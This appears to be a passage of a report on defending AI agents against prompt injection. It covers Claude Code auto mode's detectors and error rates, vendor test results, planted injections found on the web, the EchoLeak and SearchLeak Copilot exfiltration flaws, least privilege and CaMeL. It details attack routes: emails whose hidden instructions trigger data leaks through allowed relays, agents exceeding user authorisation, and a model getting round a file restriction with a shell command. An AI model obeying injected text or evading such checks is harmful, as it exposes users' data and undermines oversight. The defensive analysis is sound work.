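| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

One would expect this if some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose 27 of the 28 scenarios were completely safe, and each attempt at the remaining one had a 5.6 percent chance of success. The average success rate across all 28 would be 0.2 percent for one attempt. Over fifteen attempts, the chance of at least one success in the vulnerable scenario would be 58 percent, and the average across all 28 would be 2.1 percent.

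Many other patterns would also fit the published figures, but the example shows why a low average may not be reassuring. A company whose agent did the vulnerable task every day would face the 58 percent rather than the 2 percent. A developer therefore needs results for each scenario to see whether the agent's work resembles the ones where defenses are weak.

The attacks also came from a contest that targeted other models, so nobody had tuned them to Opus 5. An attacker who learned from each failure could have a better chance on the fifteenth attempt than on the first.

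### Figures from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI publishes much less about prompt injection with its models. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section on known attacks against connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI reports the result as a robustness score, where higher is better. In *GPT 5.5*, the newsletter writer thezvi called the card stingy compared with Anthropic's and wrote that it reveals relatively little about what is going on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for a related model, also has one short section on prompt injection.

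PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's and Google's methods but gives no success rates for either company. Microsoft uses spotlighting, Prompt Shields and strengthened system prompts. It has also developed FIDES, which tracks where an agent's information comes from and uses fixed rules to prevent indirect injection, rather than estimating whether a text is an attack. Google has announced autonomous systems that detect and respond to threats in real time.

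VentureBeat compared the disclosures of OpenAI and Google with the card for Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic separates results by type of agent, number of attempts and use of safeguards. This detail makes Anthropic's failures easy to find, and a customer could wrongly conclude that a company with no published failures has a safer product. Meta's Muse Spark did best among other developers' models in the test based on the public contest, with attackers succeeding within fifteen attempts 16.5 percent of the time. But Anthropic reported that comparison itself, and the comparison used the other companies' public services, which may or may not have had detectors running.

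### The two checks in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published more about the detectors in Claude Code than about those in its other products. Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the user to approve such actions, but users accepted 93 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users who were tired of the requests could set up a sandbox or switch off approval. Auto mode is another option, in which software checks what the agent reads and does.

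Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and it opens a web page that contains hidden instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Before the page's text reaches the model, a probe scans it for signs of an attack. If the probe flags the text, Claude Code adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the model should keep to the user's request. The text stays in place, so the agent can still use the page if the alarm was false.

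If the model obeys the page anyway, it has to request an action. Claude Code allows some actions without further checks, including reading and searching files and editing files inside the project. An injection that only changed the project's code would therefore have to get past the probe but not the action check. Anthropic relies on the project's version history to let users review such edits. A request to send passwords to an outside address would go to the action check.

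That check is a two-stage judge model, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it. The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions need only the first stage, which keeps the cost down.

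The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web page or any other tool result. An attacker therefore can't use the page to give the judge instructions directly, which avoids the weakness of judge models that Willison pointed out in 2022. In the example, the judge doesn't need the page because the user asked for a bug fix, and sending passwords to a stranger isn't part of fixing a bug.

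Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from the judge's input, because an agent could write a persuasive but wrong justification. When Anthropic included explanations and tool results, the judge did worse on the test of real dangerous actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

With this design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel a job with a particular number, the judge can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against injection.

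Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents, and the judge checks these handoffs in both directions. The agent that receives the work treats its instructions as if a user had written them, so the judge first checks whether the real user wanted that work done. When the results come back, the judge reviews everything the second agent did, in case an injection took control of it. If it flags a problem, it adds a warning but doesn't discard the results.

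### Error rates of the action check

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions. The first contains 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contains 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. In each case, either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third contains 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

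| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces the number of wrongly blocked calls by 95 percent, from about 850 to about 40. It also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The number of missed leaks rises from 18 to 57, which means the second stage loses about 4 percent of the first stage's correct detections of leaks. For overeager actions, it loses about 11 percent.

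The 17 percent concerns agents that misjudge what a user wants, with no attacker involved, so it is not the share of prompt injections that get through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked that attempt. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

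The figure is also imprecise, because nine misses out of 52 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The first stage's 6.6 percent of 52 is 3.4, which isn't a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The miss rate for synthetic leaks is more relevant to prompt injection, since attackers often want an agent to leak data. But the leaks were generated, and an attacker who studied the judge could choose actions it tends to allow. None of the three sets measures how many injections the probe catches.

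Anthropic argues that the two layers reinforce each other. An injection has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and then produce an action that the judge classifies as safe and in line with the user's wishes. The judge never receives the injected text, so wording that works on the probe or the agent can't work on the judge in the same way, which makes the layers less likely to fail together. If the attacker's goal resembles the user's task, however, the probe may miss the text and the judge may allow the action.

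### Retrying after a wrong block

At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a coding session with 200 independent checks would have a 55 percent chance of at least one wrong block. If each wrong block ended the session, users would probably switch auto mode off.

When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to find a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the block. According to Anthropic, a wrong block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If nobody can answer, it ends the session. These limits also prevent a hijacked agent from trying different versions of a harmful action indefinitely.

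Wrong blocks will sometimes cluster, because an agent that needs a particular command may propose a very similar one on its next attempt. A user whose ordinary work the judge tends to classify as dangerous, such as managing production servers, may reach the limit of three much more often than the average suggests. Users can reduce this by listing the systems they trust. By default, the judge trusts only the code repository where the agent is working.

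At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one block. Anthropic offers this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

### Tests before auto mode became the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By then, users were approving 97 percent of permission requests. But they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they paid more attention to plans than to single commands. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests are probably harmless.

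Many users had also weakened the approval system. Almost half of the users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Without auto mode, these users' commands would often have run without review.

Anthropic compared auto mode with people in a coding study, for which a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

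Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Having a person also review every command would therefore have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, since they had nothing to lose in a test environment, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. The study supports the claim that auto mode is better than routinely clicking to approve commands, but it didn't test people who review each command carefully, and the dangerous commands didn't come from injections.

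Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

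Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the judge by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the judge more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private. This can determine the correct verdict, because an upload that is routine in a private repository may be a leak in a public one.

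Apollo then used attacks that Anthropic had never received. The revised judge caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. Apollo's second set was still a fixed test, so it doesn't show how well the revised judge would detect attacks from someone who adapted to it. Anthropic also warns that 7 percent isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

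### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent:

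p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

For 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4 percent. But if a scenario that fails once would always fail, ten runs provide no more information than one. The test would then amount to 72 attempts, and the bound would be about 4 percent.

The right figure is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians can express the similarity of repeated runs as a correlation ρ, where 0 means that runs of the same scenario are independent and 1 means that they always agree. With ten runs per scenario, the effective number of attempts is

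720 / (1 + 9ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 would give about 131 effective attempts and a bound of 2.3 percent. The same reasoning applies to the browser test in the Opus 5 card, where auto mode stopped every attack in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. That result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 0.2 percent if all the attempts were independent, and up to 2.3 percent if only the scenarios were independent.

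Both bounds also hold only if the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks a user might face. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so no one had adapted them to the newer models or, as far as Anthropic reports, to auto mode. A new kind of attack could succeed at a much higher rate than either bound.

The test also provides very little evidence about what auto mode adds. With permission checks turned off and no additional safeguards, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time. If that average covers three models with 720 attempts each, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that both successes would fall in the half of the test without it.

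The results for OpenAI's Codex, a competing coding agent, are more useful for this purpose. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent of the time in Auto-review mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions. The reviewer therefore seems to have prevented about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current rate may differ. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to its own browser tools and didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

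Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said got past auto mode 80 percent of the time. The attack wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, so it doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but users need protection from both kinds of attack.

On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. The company acknowledges that auto mode can't eliminate risk and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

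## Attacks and vulnerabilities found in deployed systems

When developers test a product, they choose the attacks. Other evidence comes from injections that website owners and criminals plant for other people's AI systems to read, and from flaws that researchers find in products already in use.

### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google first used a program to find well-known attack phrases, then used its Gemini language model to assess the intent of each match and whether the text fitted the rest of the page. People reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless passages in research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Detectors also tend to block these kinds of text by mistake.

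Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible text meant to change an AI assistant's tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include extra context, which Google considers benign. Others used injections to promote their business over competitors or to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious, those meant to steal data and those meant to delete files from an AI assistant user's computer. It found only "a small number" of data theft attempts, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It thought the file-deletion example was unlikely to work, and it noticed little use of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

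Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32 percent. Google interprets this as growing interest among attackers, but it published no counts. The rise could easily be chance if the numbers were small, such as 25 malicious pages rising to 33 rather than 2,500 rising to 3,300. The monthly snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

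*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 web pages, or about one in every 124,000 pages searched. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases typical of attacks, then checked the matches.

The search for injection phrases matched 20,350 pages, but 10,674 of them contained no confirmed injection. This is a real example of the base rate problem, because more than half of the flagged pages were false positives even though the false positive rate was less than one in 100,000.

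Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers and sorted all 15,387 by purpose. Some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
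| Overriding instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 theft attempts targeted a system prompt, and four targeted other secrets. In 78 percent of all cases, the website's own operator had placed the injection, often to stop AI companies from copying material. To measure its base rate of attacks, a company has to decide whether to count such text. If its detector blocks every page with instructions telling AI systems not to copy it, users will lose access to many harmless pages.

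Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections, and one template appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. A single website operator can therefore greatly change the number of pages with injections, which is another reason to be cautious about the 32 percent rise.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by giving 13 models the pages in four formats and asking for summaries. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 3.9 percent when the models received plain text and at most 1.1 percent in formats that kept more of the page's structure. The structure can reveal that a passage is invisible to human readers, but some of the difference arose because long pages exceeded the models' input limits. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, as many models did in Perplexity's tests. The study tested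 only summaries, so it didn't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

### Attacks that a pattern search misses

Both studies began with lists of known phrases, so they could count only injections that resemble earlier ones. A count of 12,000 would imply 24,000 injections on the web if the search found 50 percent of them, and 1.2 million if it found 1 percent. Neither study measured this share, which would require a sample of pages in which someone had found all the injections by other means.

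The missed injections are unlikely to be a random selection. Attackers who want to evade filters will avoid well-known phrases first, so a pattern search finds careless attackers more easily than careful ones. The low sophistication that Google observed may be typical of the web, or it may partly result from the search method. If attackers stopped using the known phrases, the count could fall even while attacks increased. Khodayari and colleagues describe their own count as a lower bound and warn that it may miss disguised injections, those in other languages or in images, and those that a website displays only to AI agents.

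Common Crawl also excludes email, private documents and most social media, so neither study can be used to estimate how many invoices with hidden instructions reach a company's mail assistant. Perplexity's collection is closer to what users face because its agent visited the pages, but it leaves out injections that Perplexity's filters missed.

### Scams and hidden advertising

Criminals have started to use prompt injection, according to a 2026 report by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements, apparently to get the scam approved. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, but it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed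 AI ad reviewer.

Other pages promoted a phishing site that imitated a betting company, or contained instructions for agents to pay money, delete data or reveal confidential information. Unit 42 ranked these attacks by intended harm because it had little information about which ones worked. Its report is good evidence that criminals try prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

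Microsoft found that clicking some companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons also sends the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. It found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. A text detector could easily miss these instructions, since a user might sincerely ask an assistant to remember a favourite supplier.

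### EchoLeak and the four controls

The best-documented failure of a detector in a deployed product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, discovered the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make Copilot send private information to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything.

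*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses public information to examine why Microsoft's defences failed, but doesn't reproduce the attack. Three controls should have stopped the attack, and a fourth was missing.

Microsoft intended its injection classifier to catch malicious text before it reached the model. The email evaded the classifier because it read like a message to its human recipient. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of good data about real injections, and considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. A lower threshold might have caught this one, but would probably also have flagged many genuine requests from colleagues and suppliers. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text so that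 the model doesn't treat it as instructions. That might have helped, but it depends on the model not following instructions in labelled text. Neither account identifies a control on the incoming text that would certainly have stopped the attack.

Copilot also removed links to outside websites from the model's answers, because a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the server. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed an equivalent one, much as a text detector misses a reworded attack. Here, though, the application can prevent the failure completely by checking every address the browser is about to load or open, however the model wrote it, and allowing only approved ones.

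The next control was the browser's content security policy, a list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request, which the researchers used as a relay. Leaving such services off the list would have prevented the automatic leak. Reddy and Gujral also propose loading images only through a proxy that accepts addresses the application has signed. With either measure, an employee could still have clicked on a link, so the link filter had to work too.

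Copilot had no control separating emails sent from outside the organisation from confidential internal files. It could read whatever the employee could read, and it combined text from both sources when preparing an answer. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation" and regards it as a breach of least privilege, because an outside email shouldn't be able to draw on internal data. Separating the two would have left the attack with little of value to steal, but it would also have prevented Copilot from answering a question that required both a supplier's email and an internal contract.

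Reddy and Gujral rated eight defences against six steps of the attack. They expected four to block the final automatic leak: lists of approved addresses, a strict content policy, the signed image proxy and human approval. They gave separating sources a negative rating for that step, although they write elsewhere that the attack would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer internal questions. Both can be true because the attack needed every step to work, so a defence could succeed by stopping an early one. The ratings are theoretical. One sentence in the paper refers to tests, but Reddy and Gujral make clear in the limitations section that they ran no experiments.

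Accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict the use of outside messages, which might explain the discrepancy.

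Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything, and said it knew of no customers who had been attacked through it. The details became public on June 11. Willison (2025) described the attack as an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products, and as another case of the lethal trifecta.

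### SearchLeak and a check that ran too late

A year later, the data security company Varonis disclosed a related flaw in Copilot's search of company data, CVE-2026-42824. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that required an employee to click once on a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft website, so tools that look for links to suspicious sites were unlikely to flag it. It contained instructions that Copilot treated as the employee's own search request. Copilot then searched the employee's mail, calendar and files, and the attacker could extract information through an image, as in EchoLeak.

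Copilot's output check ran too late. It neutralised dangerous code in each finished answer, but the browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it and had already requested the image before the check ran. A more accurate check at the same point would also have failed. Any detector that waits for a complete answer has this weakness if the application shows the answer piece by piece. Varonis recommends checking output at the moment of display. Varonis doesn't mention an injection classifier, so the case provides no evidence about how well one works.

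The content policy failed because, as in EchoLeak, a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses. Varonis advises companies to review their lists for such services.

In SearchLeak, the attacker's text entered as the user's request, so separating outside emails from internal files wouldn't have stopped the attack. A check that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, could also have failed, because it would have treated the attacker's instructions as that request. Asking the employee for confirmation before running a search that came from a link would probably have helped.

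Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak. It classed the flaw as critical but scored it only 6.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, the same score as EchoLeak.

### The detection rate behind a vulnerability report

Ravia's report shows that an attack could get past all the defences of a widely used product at once, which a test of a single detector can't show. In both this case and the one in the SearchLeak report, the content policy was the last barrier to an automatic leak. A stricter list in that policy would have stopped the leak even though every earlier check had failed.

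Neither report can provide a detection rate, because researchers publish attacks that work, and emails that a classifier blocks don't get vulnerability numbers. The EchoLeak report would have been the same whether Microsoft's classifier had stopped 999 of every 1,000 injections sent to Copilot's users or only ten. Ravia calls the classifier easy to bypass but doesn't say how many emails it blocked during the research. Severity scores don't fill this gap, because they rate how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage would result, not how often a defence works.

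The absence of known exploitation is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* discusses ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that let an email trigger the theft of data from a user's inbox. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users, but the stolen data would have left from the AI service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring tools might not have recorded the theft. A classifier that misses an attack also gives investigators no alert to follow up.

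### Microsoft's layered defence

Microsoft (2025) described its defences against indirect prompt injection in July 2025, two months after fixing EchoLeak. It distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Detection is the second of its three stages of defence.

| Stage | Main techniques | Type of defence |
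|---|---|---|
| Preventing injection | Carefully written system prompts; spotlighting | Probabilistic |
| Detecting injection | Prompt Shields | Probabilistic |
| Preventing harm | Access controls; blocking known ways of sending data out | Deterministic |
| Preventing harm that remains possible | Asking the user to approve an action | Depends on the user |

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available, but says that detecting injections deterministically is still an open research problem. It therefore designs its products so that an injection that gets past Prompt Shields shouldn't harm customers. Microsoft also advises other developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable. It compares its approach to protections against memory errors in ordinary software. Programmers try to avoid such errors, and operating systems make the remaining ones harder to exploit.

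Prompt Shields is still useful in this design because any attacks it blocks don't reach the later controls, which might have undiscovered gaps. It also sends alerts to Microsoft's security monitoring software, where a company's staff can compare them with other suspicious events. An alert about an email may seem unimportant until staff see that the recipient's account also tried to contact an unfamiliar server.

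The controls in the last stage also have drawbacks. A company can use sensitivity labels to limit which files Copilot uses, but Copilot becomes less helpful with the labelled files, and someone has to label them correctly. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email but leaves the user to send it. This safeguard depends on users reading the drafts, but the paid testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

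A deterministic control also guarantees only what its developers specified. After Johann Rehberger reported a way to steal data through images, Microsoft blocked that method and said it had looked for variants. SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed eleven months after Microsoft described this policy, still used images to steal data. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser correctly enforced the list of approved sites, but the list contained a mistake. Developers can correct such a mistake and verify that the relay no longer works, whereas retraining a classifier on a missed email doesn't guarantee that it will catch reworded versions.

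## Detection alongside authentication, sandboxing and least privilege

Controls that limit what a program can do are much older than language models. Developers built them partly because an outsider can sometimes get a trusted program to misuse its authority, and an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email is a new case of that problem.

### The confused deputy

David C compares language models to a confused deputy, a trusted program misled in this way. Suppose a company's print server can open every file on the network, and an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the server to print it. If the server checks only its own permissions, the employee gets the payroll without stealing a password or breaking into anything. The usual fix is for the server to check whether the person asking may open the file.

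The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with British, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, applies least privilege to agents. In one scenario, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log attributes these actions to a trusted agent, so the fraud takes longer to notice. In another scenario, someone outside the IT department asks an agent that installs security updates to delete the firewall logs as well. The agent does so because it has permission to write almost anywhere.

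Checking the permissions of the person who asked would prevent the second case. Help Net Security's *Engineering trust*, by a security lead for Fitbit's health coach, recommends attaching the user's identity to every action, so that a manipulated agent can't do anything the user isn't authorised to do. This is much less useful against the invoice with hidden instructions, because the assistant is working for a user who is allowed to read the files and send mail. The stranger who wrote the invoice has neither permission, but the system checks only the user's permissions, so every check succeeds.

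David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so the assistant couldn't do so either after opening the stranger's invoice. The rule is simple but restrictive, because an assistant that had opened even one outside email could no longer search the user's files to compare the invoice with the signed contract.

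### What each control stops

Most companies combine several less drastic controls.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Strangers who try to give the assistant tasks directly | Instructions in content that a genuine user asks the assistant to read |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Use of accounts or data outside the credential's scope, or after it expires | Misuse within its scope while it is valid |
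| Sandbox | Access to files, programs and networks outside the sandbox | Misuse of anything the task needs inside it |
| Least privilege | Actions for which the agent has no tool, and leaks of data it can't read | Misuse of the remaining tools and data |
| Approval by a person | Actions that the person recognises as wrong | Actions that look normal, or that the person approves without reading |
| Detection | Attacks that the detector recognises | Attacks that it misses |

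Authentication identifies the user but doesn't identify who wrote the text the assistant reads on the user's behalf. It is still necessary, because without it an attacker could pose as the user and wouldn't need an injection.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a program use a service. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns against permanent keys that several agents share, since an attacker who steals one can impersonate any of them. A token that expires after an hour limits the damage, but only if the service checks it at each request. Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts, so an attacker can exploit that approval long after it should have lapsed. For coding agents, Willison suggests using only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that an attacker who steals them gains little.

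A developer can also keep the credential away from the agent. An employee of the security company Sophos described one such arrangement in SC Media, in which the agent requests an action and a separate process adds the credential. If the agent can still choose where the request goes, a hijacked agent could send the credential to an attacker. A stricter version fixes the destination and the format, so the agent can choose only the tool and its parameters. The Sophos employee found no single project that provides all of this, so a company would have to build some of it.

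According to the same article, most agent software comes with a sandbox, but users usually have to switch it on. A sandbox doesn't protect anything the agent needs for its work. If an agent legitimately holds a secret and has internet access, it can leak the secret from inside the sandbox.

Sandboxes and access restrictions can fail too. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor whose conference talk Infosecurity Magazine covered, mentioned attacks in which the agent's output redefined the limits of its sandbox. Willison describes a related weakness in Google's coding tool Antigravity, which by default refused to open certain files that might contain passwords. The restriction applied only to the file-reading tool, and the model bypassed it by running a command to read the files. An operating system restriction on the whole process would have covered both routes.

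Least privilege removes an application's access to tools and data it doesn't need, before an attacker can misuse them. In Help Net Security's example, a health agent that only needs to read step counts shouldn't be able to change someone's medical history. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. Excessive permissions like these are easy to grant at the start and then forget, particularly when other agents come to depend on them.

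Users tire of approving actions, as Anthropic's figures on permission requests suggest. Approval also covers only the actions for which the developer chose to require it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because that seemed harmless, but researchers showed that such a message could leak data when the user opened it.

### CaMeL

Under all of these controls, the model still selects which actions to take with its tools. Some researchers have instead designed agents in which outside text can't determine the actions. Willison proposed an early version, the Dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. It uses a privileged model, which receives the user's request and can use tools but never receives outside text, and a quarantined model, which processes the outside text and has no tools. The application stores the quarantined model's answers under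 labels such as "email summary 1". The privileged model can use a label to have the application display a summary without receiving the summary itself.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that this design still lets an attacker change the values used in a plan without changing its steps. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

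Their own system, CaMeL, is meant to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. It works from the request alone, so nothing in the notes can add a step.
2. A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out one step at a time. When a step involves outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a fixed form, such as an email address.
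3. The interpreter attaches labels to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Any value derived from the notes is labelled as coming from the notes, including Bob's address.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. A rule might always allow reading the notes, but allow sending a document only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the application can ask the user.

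If the attacker's address reaches the fourth step, the interpreter stops the email because the address came from an untrusted source and isn't on the list of trusted recipients. Ordinary software does the labelling and checking, so the interpreter doesn't have to assess whether the notes look suspicious, and the wording of the attack makes no difference.

The AgentDojo benchmark measures both how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. Both matter because an agent that did nothing would block every attack but complete no tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark and provides strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. That is mainly a claim about security, not about how many tasks the agent completes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites AgentDojo results for Task Shield, which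 checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. Attacks succeeded 2.07 percent of the time, and the agent completed 69.79 percent of its tasks. An attacker who adapted to Task Shield might succeed more often. CaMeL's guarantee should hold however the attacker words the text, provided that the interpreter and the rules are correct.

Someone has to write those rules and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. They also expect some users to tire of approval requests, and say that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't simply add more AI, but he was nervous about any system that requires users to think about security policies.

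The design also can't detect a false account number in an invoice, because its labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true. The user's request must also contain enough information for a plan. "Summarise the invoices" does, but "deal with whatever came in over the weekend" doesn't, because the right actions depend on the contents of the emails.

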